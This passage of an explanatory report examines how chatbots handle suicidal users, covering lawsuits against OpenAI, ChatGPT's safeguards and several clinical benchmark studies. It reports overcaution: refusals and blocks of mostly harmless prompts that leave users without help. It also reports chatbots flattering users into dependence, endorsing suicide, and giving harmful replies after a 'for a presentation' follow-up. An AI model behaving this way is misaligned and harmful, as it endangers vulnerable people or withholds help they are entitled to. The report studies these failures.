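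Both claims involve strict liability, which means that a plaintiff does not have to prove the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which strict product liability would not apply. This is one of the central disputes in San Francisco. The February order settled only how the cases would proceed, so it does not help either side on this point. (In the Garcia case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida had let product liability claims go ahead in 2025.)

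The families also claim negligence, which covers services as well as products but requires proof of carelessness. For this claim, the Raines focus on the company's conduct rather than just the model. They allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google by a day and overruled staff who wanted more time, compressing months of safety testing into a week. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* adds an allegation that OpenAI removed safeguards before Adam died.

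The Raines' claims fit the socio-technical argument quite well, because a jury would have to consider the model, the warnings, the testing and the managers' decisions together. But their central claim, about design, depends on showing that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot, so if they prove it, they will also have shown how much a technical measure could have done.

### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June under its consumer protection law, and its attorney general wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

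The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples of unsafe output include replies that promoted suicide or failed to discourage it, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

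These suits largely avoid the causation problem the Raines face. A state can generally win a deception claim by proving that a company misled consumers, without showing that the product caused any particular death. But OpenAI could answer such a claim partly by changing what it says about ChatGPT, without changing the chatbot's replies.

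## How OpenAI changed ChatGPT's handling of suicidal users

In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI gave only the percentage, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

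The estimate leaves out users who only hint at suicide. It also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. Suppose the true share were 0.05%, and OpenAI's system found all of those users but also wrongly counted one in every 1,000 others. It would report 0.15%, three times the true share. The estimate could also be too low if the system misses many of these users.

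The figure of 1.2 million users a week is based on what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied, so it doesn't measure harm. Someone who got an excellent reply and rang a friend counts the same as someone who got a terrible one. Like the number of suicides among ChatGPT's users, the figure can't establish whether the chatbot made anyone suicidal. But with this many users, even rare failures matter, because if one in 1,000 of them received a dangerous reply, that would be 1,200 people a week.

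### Detection, routing and replies

ChatGPT already had some safeguards when the Raines sued. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. Classifiers blocked replies that broke the rules, and ChatGPT referred suicidal users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK.

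The first big change was to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI announced this plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the suit. By the end of September it was testing the routing, and some GPT-4o users reacted strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decides message by message and switches models only temporarily. ChatGPT names the model if the user asks. OpenAI reported in October that routing was in use, but its 2026 announcements concentrate on improving the default model, which would make routing less important.

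Detection now extends beyond a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. The notes address the Raines' complaint that ChatGPT's memory made it more personal without making it more careful. In OpenAI's tests, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a little worrying because a mistake in a note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

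OpenAI also retrained the model using guides to good and bad answers, which it wrote and had clinicians review. In one published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT replies that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". The Raines allege that ChatGPT told Adam almost the opposite about his brother.

ChatGPT now shows local crisis lines, which remain the usual form of referral, but it doesn't always show them when it should. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's charity Common Sense Media, found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals the testers considered necessary. OpenAI replied that its own, larger data showed under-18s seeing hotline information more often. Other chatbots are good at spotting distress but also often fail to refer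 people to help, according to Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026).

### What the clinicians found

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with the October 2025 update. They wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of replies from different models and advised on the approach. OpenAI published these results for suicide and self-harm:

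| Test | Compared with | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations (630 in the sample) | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 91% compliant with OpenAI's rules, up from 77% |
| Estimate from real use | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% fewer replies that fell short of the rules |

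OpenAI chose the difficult conversations because models were likely to fail in them, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The company did not publish that rate, so the 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, a big difference when over a million people are affected.

The clinicians seem to have found a smaller improvement over the August version of GPT-5 than the automated grader, which found 61% fewer failures (9% instead of 23%). OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that also held for self-harm, the clinicians' 52% reduction from GPT-4o would imply an improvement of at most 36% over the August version. This comparison is rough because the tests used different conversations.

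Across all the mental health subjects they rated, pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other. If half the replies were undesirable, guessing would produce 50% agreement, which would put the clinicians roughly halfway between chance and complete agreement. People can agree on what makes a reply harmful, as the experts consulted by Liao and colleagues mostly did, and still disagree about a particular reply. A score of 91% therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's rules, which some of its own clinicians might have applied differently.

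Later figures are even harder to interpret. In May 2026 OpenAI reported, without giving the starting scores, that safe replies about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% when the signs of danger were spread over several conversations. In October 2025 it had claimed over 95% reliability in long conversations. A score of 95% cannot rise by half, so the new test must have been harder or scored differently.

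OpenAI wrote these tests and graded its own model on them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports broad agreement at a March workshop at OpenAI's offices that it is not enough for companies to test their own systems against their own rules. Outside tests have gaps too. For example, *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that examines only the model's text, not pop-ups or anything human staff do afterwards.

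### Telling a parent or a friend

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can set hours when a linked account won't work, but cannot read the teenager's conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or app notification. Both parent and teenager have to opt in (Fortune, 2026), so the teenagers who most want to hide something can decline.

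In August 2026 OpenAI added parent alerts about eating disorders as part of a stricter version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute then discussed suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and none triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered any, and Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two in total.

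OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that linking accounts can take several hours and that much of the testing happened before the linking was complete. Common Sense Media answered that some of the test accounts had been linked long enough, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account because of a crisis that evening may wrongly believe the alerts already work.

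Since January 2026, OpenAI has also tried to identify teenagers who claim to be adults. A model estimates users' ages from signals such as when they are active, what they discuss and how long they have had the account. Anyone estimated to be under 18 is supposed to get the teen version automatically. Sam Altman had promised on OpenAI's website to use the under-18 version when in doubt, and said the company might ask some adults for identification. In the institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI says that it deliberately combines several signals, that this may take up to two weeks, and that some extra protection applies in the meantime.

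Adults have had their own version of the alerts since May 2026, called Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, if possible within an hour.
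4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. It contains no details from the chat.

The feature works only for people who set it up in advance, which may be difficult for someone already in crisis, as NPR pointed out in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

OpenAI has published before-and-after scores for ChatGPT's replies, but its announcements of parental alerts and Trusted Contact include no such results. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, it is impossible to tell how many would have stopped anyway.

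### Emergency services and the police

In the most serious cases, ChatGPT tells users to seek emergency help, but OpenAI's staff do not normally call for them. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The following month Altman promised an exception for under-18s with suicidal thoughts. The company would try to reach their parents and, if it couldn't and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities.

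It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever referred a self-harm case to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, covers police referrals for threats to other people but does not mention them for self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown.

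A high threshold for calling the police is also risky. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Staff had reviewed the account but did not report it because, as OpenAI told a Canadian minister, they found no "credible and imminent planning". That case involved violence against others, but reviewers of suicidal messages also have to judge from text alone whether someone is about to act.

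### How many alarms would be false

OpenAI compares detecting suicidal users to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. This happens because the base rate is low, meaning that few of the people tested have the disease. Toxicity classifiers have the same problem when applied to detoxified models, whose output is rarely toxic.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the users who are at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of those who are not (its specificity). These numbers are invented, and rather generous. Among 800 million users, 1.2 million of them at risk, the detector flags:

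- 0.95 × 1.2 million = 1.14 million people at risk
- 0.01 × 798.8 million = 7.99 million people not at risk

The detector flags about 9.1 million people a week, but only one in eight of them is at risk. It also misses 60,000 people who are at risk.

Better specificity would help enormously:

| Specificity | People flagged each week | Share of them at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.1 million | 12% |
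| 99.9% | 1.9 million | 59% |
| 99.99% | 1.2 million | 93% |

The table assumes that sensitivity stays at 95%, which would take a better detector and not just a higher threshold.

When one flagged person in eight is at risk, any automatic response reaches seven people who don't need it for each one who might. It is worthwhile only if it helps that one person more than seven times as much as it harms each of the others. A gentle question about suicidal thoughts easily meets this standard, because it gives someone who is serious a chance to talk and takes only a few seconds of everyone else's time.

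The user's answer is also a second test. Suppose 70% of the people at risk said yes, as did 2% of the others, perhaps because they were still joking. About 960,000 people would then have said yes, and five in six of them would be at risk. But 342,000 people at risk would have said no, so ChatGPT should stay cautious even after a "no". If OpenAI's rules once barred such questions, as the Raines allege, the company gave up an easy way to tell a real emergency from a false alarm.

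Human review is the next step, and it takes a lot of labor. At five minutes per conversation and 35 hours a week, reading all 9.1 million would take about 22,000 people. Reading only conversations with users who had said yes would take about 2,300. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact team as small, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with disturbing messages. The software therefore has to filter out nearly all cases before anyone reads them.

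Calling parents after the first flag would needlessly alarm seven families for every one with a child at risk. Waiting until worrying messages have continued for weeks, as ChatGPT seemed to do in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, would reduce false alarms. Waiting makes sense for vague hints, but much less for a teenager who states a plan outright on the first day.

The group relevant to the police is much smaller, because most people who express suicidal intent are not about to act on it. If 1% of the 1.2 million were in immediate danger, and a detector of immediate danger had the same accuracy, only one in 700 of the people it flagged would be in such danger. Sending officers on the basis of that flag alone would be indefensible, so someone would first have to read the conversation and preferably talk to the person.

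### Privacy, autonomy and unwanted rescue

Having a person check an alert reduces the user's privacy, because a stranger reads what the user may never have told anyone. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and keeps the details from parents and contacts, but the fact that someone is suicidal is itself very private. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to American medical privacy law.

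Clinicians also break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and some crisis lines call emergency services, which is the usual defence of OpenAI's approach. But clinicians work under a legal duty of care and can question the patient first, while OpenAI's reviewers judge a conversation they took no part in. No human talks to the user unless the user calls a crisis line or a parent or contact gets in touch. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which the first helper connects the person directly to the next, whereas ChatGPT mostly just provides a number. One study of teenagers with depression and anxiety found that warm handoffs led to more engagement with care than electronic referrals.

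Police visits can be dangerous. Stakeholders told Saltz and Leibowicz that "active rescue", meaning emergency intervention, can go badly, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. If users learned that answering "yes" to ChatGPT's question might bring police to their door, fewer of those at risk would say yes, making detection less accurate even if the software stayed the same.

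There is also a strong case against complete privacy. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Complete privacy keeps anyone who could help someone like her from finding out.

Trusted Contact is a reasonable compromise for adults because they choose in advance who may be told. It might not have helped Rottenberg, since someone who wants nobody to know may never nominate a contact. Consent is harder to settle for teenagers. An alert may be risky if the parents who would receive it are causing the teenager's distress. This is another reason to have a person check each case, though a reviewer may not be able to tell from the chat what the family is like.

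### Practice at Anthropic, Google and other companies

Saltz and Leibowicz compared other companies' published policies as of February 2026. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, and a classifier for suicide and self-harm triggers a banner with crisis resources. A banner suits an imperfect classifier because a false alarm causes the user very little inconvenience. Anthropic also audits its models for sycophancy, including agreement with a user's hopeless thoughts.

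Google's policy for Gemini was more restrictive. If a prompt seemed very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini showed crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. This prevents a harmful reply, but it also cuts off the user, which makes false alarms more harmful. In a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, Gemini would not directly answer even a question about how many Americans die by suicide each year.

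Meta offers an optional safety classifier to developers who build on its Llama models. DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention self-harm. The companies have no common benchmark, so any scores they publish for their own models cannot be compared with OpenAI's 91%.

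## Clinicians' tests of chatbots with simulated and real users at risk

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) could become a common benchmark because anyone can download it and run it on any chatbot. Spring Health, an American mental health company, released the first version in October 2025 and revised it after consulting clinicians, AI developers and people who had been suicidal. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that testing one company's model costs about $220.

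### How VERA-MH works

One language model plays the user, using one of 100 personas. Each persona has an age, a history of suicidal thoughts, a recent trigger and a tendency to reveal a lot or a little. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at no risk. The first simulated users wrote in polished paragraphs, thanked the chatbot profusely and stated their moods between asterisks. Spring Health's team now tells the model to write as the persona would and to leave once the chatbot has nothing more to offer, and many of the simulated users leave, apparently frustrated.

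A second model then judges the whole conversation on five points:

- whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk
- whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts or safety
- whether it guided the user to human help
- whether it was supportive without endorsing suicidal thinking
- whether it was open about the limits of AI and avoided harmful content

The judge grades each point as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm", or marks it as not relevant. To choose a grade, it answers up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious failures. The first failure it finds determines the grade for that point, so one serious lapse outweighs any number of good replies, which is reasonable in a safety test.

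The team first gave the judge the entire rubric at once, but could not tell why it had chosen a grade. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer narrow questions. In that study, Llama 3.3 70B judged replies against written safety rules, one of which required a crisis resource in dangerous cases. The model called for a crisis resource in 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked it only whether those 55 replies contained one, it answered yes for 54.

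### Six clinicians and 90 conversations

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared the judge's ratings with clinicians' ratings. They used an earlier version of VERA-MH, with ten personas, none under 18, to generate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six licensed clinicians shared the rating, with three independently grading each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part.

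The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or just under 17%. If the same grades had been assigned at random, the pairs would have disagreed about 72% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.77. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

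GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority view, measured by alpha, was 0.81. Three other models used as judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. The judges were weaker at catching the worst failures. Depending on the model, they recognised 77% to 85% of the cases the clinicians graded as high potential for harm.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which also paid for the study. They had trained together on the rubric and received feedback between batches. The 0.77 therefore shows that trained colleagues can apply this rubric consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might agree less. In more than a quarter of the disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm", which can happen when a single answer decides the grade.

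Most of the serious failures were omissions. In half of the 90 conversations, the GPT-4o judge found that the chatbot had failed to ask about suicidal thoughts or safety when it should have. It found only two conversations in which the chatbot had shared information about methods.

The simulated users were less convincing than the judge. The clinicians gave them a median of 4 out of 5 for realism as people with mental health problems, but 3 for how they wrote. The users' openness about their suicidal thoughts matched their instructions in only 36.5% of the ratings. This is a weakness because a chatbot is most likely to miss people who only hint at suicide. The personas are also public, so a developer could train a model to do well with them.

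### What single questions miss

The 2025 RAND study used a simpler test. Researchers put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and compared the directness of the answers with clinicians' ratings of each question's risk. In Lyu and colleagues' summary, the main problem was that the chatbots did not distinguish between the middle levels of risk.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked newer models the same 30 questions, 100 times each. They also tested Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Slingshot AI makes Ash and employs four of the paper's six authors. GPT-5 directly answered all of the lowest-risk questions, 62% of the medium-risk ones, 34% of the high-risk ones and none of the highest-risk ones. Ash never answered a high-risk question directly, but it also directly answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk ones, which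 include requests for statistics.

Ash looks safest if the aim is to withhold answers, but GPT-5 followed the clinicians' ratings more closely. The test cannot show which approach is better for users. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low score might reflect good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

One follow-up message can change the result. The same team tested prompts about self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, then sent a follow-up saying the answer was for a presentation. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave harmful replies 12.7% of the time before that message and 58.1% after it. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on two older tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish among the better models.

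### Chatbots as people actually use them

VERA-MH normally tests a model through a developer's connection. Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI instead tested products through their public interfaces, in 960 simulated conversations they published in October 2026. None of the companies whose products they tested helped run the study.

Liao and colleagues counted five or more harmful flags in more than 80% of conversations with Grok and with each of the Character.AI characters, compared with 76.7% for Replika, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Even so, almost half of the conversations with Claude had at least one flag.

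The products also responded differently when the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. The share of heavily flagged conversations fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the danger in 62% to 88% of conversations at the first stage, but in only 17% to 28% at the second, when the user was more explicit. Part of this change may come from the judge, which could be stricter about explicit messages.

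Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful replies but did not check the labels that the judge, GPT-5.4, assigned to the conversations, as Bentley and colleagues did for VERA-MH. The exact counts from Singapore therefore deserve less confidence than the broad ranking. GPT-5.4 may have favoured the other OpenAI model, but that would not explain why Claude did better than that model.

### When the user says no

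For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of California San Diego, who reported no outside funding, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. The user's opening statements ranged across conversations from a wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

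All 17 chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in their first reply. They would all have scored nearly full marks on a test that checked only for this.

After the first refusal, they behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. But persistence was only one part of the response:

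| Chatbot | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

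Gemini kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude asked about safety and often returned to the referral later. The first two columns cover little more than one reply per conversation for Claude and about ten for Gemini, because the script moved on as soon as a chatbot stopped recommending help.

Only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it. Lay helpers learn to ask this as a basic part of their training, since someone who fears the cost of care needs a different answer from someone who had a bad experience with a crisis line. However, the scripted user could not have given either reason and would have answered with another stock refusal.

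In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one persisted less. Persistence fell most in OpenAI's two pairs, by about half. Nobody knows how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral, so the newer versions are not necessarily worse in this respect. The more worrying finding is that the chatbots that stopped repeating referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

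The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that consumer apps may add. They used another model, Grok 4.3, to label the content of replies, and one person checked the labels on 100 replies.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 unscripted conversations between real users and the chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. The users had agreed to share their data for research.

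Ash has two safeguards. The conversational model can recommend a crisis line, and a separate safety classifier can display a banner with crisis resources. To look for failures, the researchers had another language model search the conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it flagged 800. The classifier had already detected 456 of these, so clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed risk in 80. The conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of those. The other three all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

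The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But many of the 800 were false alarms, and the classifier had already handled most of the others. Among the 80 confirmed cases that depended on the conversational model alone, the rate was 3.75%. Both numbers are correct, but the second is a better measure of how well the model works as a backup.

The search could have missed people at risk, so clinicians also read 600 random conversations without seeing the software's decisions. Six contained signs of risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. When a sample of *n* contains no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is one in 200 conversations. That is reassuring about conversations in general, but most of them involve no risk. The sample of conversations with signs of risk is tiny, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true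 success rate as low as 54%.

The real conversations contained things a simulation would probably have missed. One user had invented a code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user wrote only in code, the classifier detected nothing, but the conversational model interpreted the code and gave crisis resources.

The audit also shows how staffing can affect a technical threshold. In September, the clinicians reviewed every undetected conversation that the search model had flagged in at least one of four runs. This produced more false alarms than they could handle, so in December they reviewed only those flagged in at least three runs.

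The audit comes closer to studying human interaction than tests with simulated users do. But like OpenAI's own evaluations, it measures what the chatbot wrote, and the researchers did not check whether anyone used the crisis line.

### A safety layer that improved the replies

The strongest evidence for a technical measure comes from Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, a health technology company that funded the study together with a European Union programme. They built a safety layer that works with an existing chatbot without retraining it:

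1. A small classifier reads each message together with the conversation so far, and flags possible danger to the user or to others.
2. A larger model checks the flag, to rule out figures of speech and accounts of past events.
3. If the danger seems real, the system adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt, based on clinical guidelines, and the chatbot writes its reply with them in view.

The researchers simulated conversations with users based on 200 profiles, most adapted from real accounts of mental health problems. Each conversation had two versions that were identical until the layer first intervened, and then one continued with the layer and the other without it. Five psychologists from outside the company judged how well the chatbot had responded to the danger, without knowing that they were comparing two versions.

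These are the estimated chances that a psychologist would call the response proper:

| Chatbot | Without the layer | With the layer | Gain in percentage points (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% | 59.2 (39.3 to 73.5) |
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% | 25.6 (7.2 to 50.0) |

The layer brought a fairly weak open model up to the level of a much stronger commercial one. Because each pair shared the same history, differences between users cannot explain the gain. With the layer, the chatbots were not clearly more likely to overreact, and the psychologists did not find them colder.

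The layer flagged 92% of the conversations in which at least one psychologist saw danger, though in about a third it did so later than the psychologists. It also flagged 15% of the safe conversations, always for danger to other people. The psychologists did not rate the chatbot's responses to these false alarms, so the study may understate the harm from overreaction.

### How technical was the improvement?

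Sword Health's layer is a technical measure, but clinicians helped write its instructions, and other clinicians judged the replies. The instructions call for supportive validation, clarifying questions and suitable crisis resources, and the scoring guide uses much the same criteria. The study therefore shows, in part, that a chatbot gives replies clinicians like when it receives clinicians' instructions at the right moment.

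That result is useful, but it supports the strong thesis only in that the technical work came after clinicians had defined a good reply. The software produced the whole gain without a new employee or regulation, so the result does not suggest that technical work does less good than other changes.

It is less clear which part of the software produced this result. Areias and colleagues did not test a chatbot that had the same clinical instructions in its prompt from the start and no classifier. If that chatbot had done as well, the instructions would explain most of the result. The psychologists also agreed only moderately on which responses were proper (alpha 0.43), so 87.5% does not mean that clinicians in general would approve of seven replies in eight.

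Even when clinicians are involved in a project, other people may make some of the value judgements. In the project by Lyu and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine, two trainee clinical psychologists settled four safety rules for replies. The rest of the team decided that the software should assume the worst whenever a case was unclear. After a revision, the system blocked 16% of replies to a set of borderline but mostly harmless prompts, up from 6%. The clinicians' changes to the rules accounted for a net six of the 50 extra blocks, and most of the others came from the team's rewording of the questions used to assess each conversation. The clinicians saw the increase in blocked replies and kept the cautious default, although there was no evidence that it would catch any crisis the alternatives would miss.

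### Do referrals protect users or companies?

When a chatbot's reply is blocked, the user gets a standard message, often a referral. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some companies design chatbots this way mainly to limit their liability. A teenager who describes their distress for the first time and gets a hotline number may feel dismissed and not try again. Other users may be unable to afford the recommended care or may have had bad experiences with it. For them, the researchers say, a chatbot that refuses to talk withholds the only help available at that moment.

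They want chatbots to act like trained community helpers, such as teachers or religious leaders who learn to respond to a crisis without being clinicians. A chatbot would ask directly about the danger, keep talking, and look for a next step the user would accept, such as joining a local support group or practising a call to a crisis line. It would also tell the user that trained people are more reliable. Saltz and Leibowicz likewise suggest that abandoning a user in crisis may itself harm them.

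Kaveladze and colleagues argue their case without running a trial. Microsoft Research supported their work, and Microsoft employed seven of the authors for at least part of it. The paper proposes that governments consider protecting developers from liability if their chatbots follow agreed guidelines, which could benefit Microsoft. This possible conflict of interest matters because the paper criticises companies for protecting themselves, but its claims about users could still be right.

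The study of refusals suggests that they are right about only some chatbots. Gemini 3.7 Flash offered to continue the conversation in 0.7% of its replies after a refusal, which is close to the behaviour they describe. But all except the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue at least 82.5% of the time. For those chatbots, the greater danger may be that they continue the conversation, stop mentioning other help and gradually replace it.

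Standard referrals have the advantage of being predictable. A prewritten message gives the right number every time and carries no risk of affirming that life is hopeless, whereas a chatbot that keeps talking can make new mistakes in every reply. But a chatbot can give a referral and continue the conversation. Sword Health's layer made chatbots better at offering help without making them noticeably less warm, though the psychologists agreed with each other even less about warmth than about the response to danger (alpha 0.30).

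### Evidence that chatbots help

Safety tests measure harm, so a chatbot that helped nobody could still pass them. Stamatis and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Li, Zhang, Lee, Kraut and Mohr, which found that conversational agents reduced symptoms of depression and distress. It appeared only a year after ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about current models. A trial of Tessa from the same period found no measurable effect on depression or anxiety.

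Slingshot AI has also reported that depression and anxiety fell among people who used Ash. That study followed users in ordinary life, without randomly assigning anyone to use it or not. People often seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Neither result is about suicidal thoughts, which can persist even when general distress eases.

Users often value the help. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey of American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals, and were less worried about harm. Their views matter for deciding what help to offer, but the survey could not include anyone who had died.

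### Why these tests do not count deaths or attempts

None of these tests measures whether a chatbot prevents suicides or suicide attempts. Simulated users have no real outcomes to measure, and the audit of Ash used anonymised conversations that the researchers could not link to later events.

Suicide is also so rare that a trial would have to be extremely large. If a better chatbot reduced suicides by a fifth from the world rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need to follow about 3.9 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

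Belli and colleagues cite American figures for 2024 of more than 48,000 suicide deaths and 2.2 million attempts, or roughly 46 attempts for each death. At that ratio, a trial that counted attempts would need about 86,000 people in each group. The researchers would have to contact participants again months later, and those who had attempted suicide might be the least likely to reply.

Recruiting only people at high risk would make a trial smaller, but suicide is hard to predict even among them. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A trial would need nearly 10,000 people in each group for two years to detect a one-fifth reduction in that rate. Researchers could not ethically give half the participants a chatbot they believed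 to be dangerous.

Researchers could compare two responses that clinicians consider acceptable. When a user declines a referral to a crisis line, for example, one version of a chatbot might repeat the referral and another might ask what makes calling difficult. With users' consent, researchers could count how many contacted a crisis line that day and ask them about suicidal thoughts a week later. A company with millions of users could recruit enough people for such a trial quickly.

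## Character.AI, the Garcia lawsuit and California's companion chatbot law

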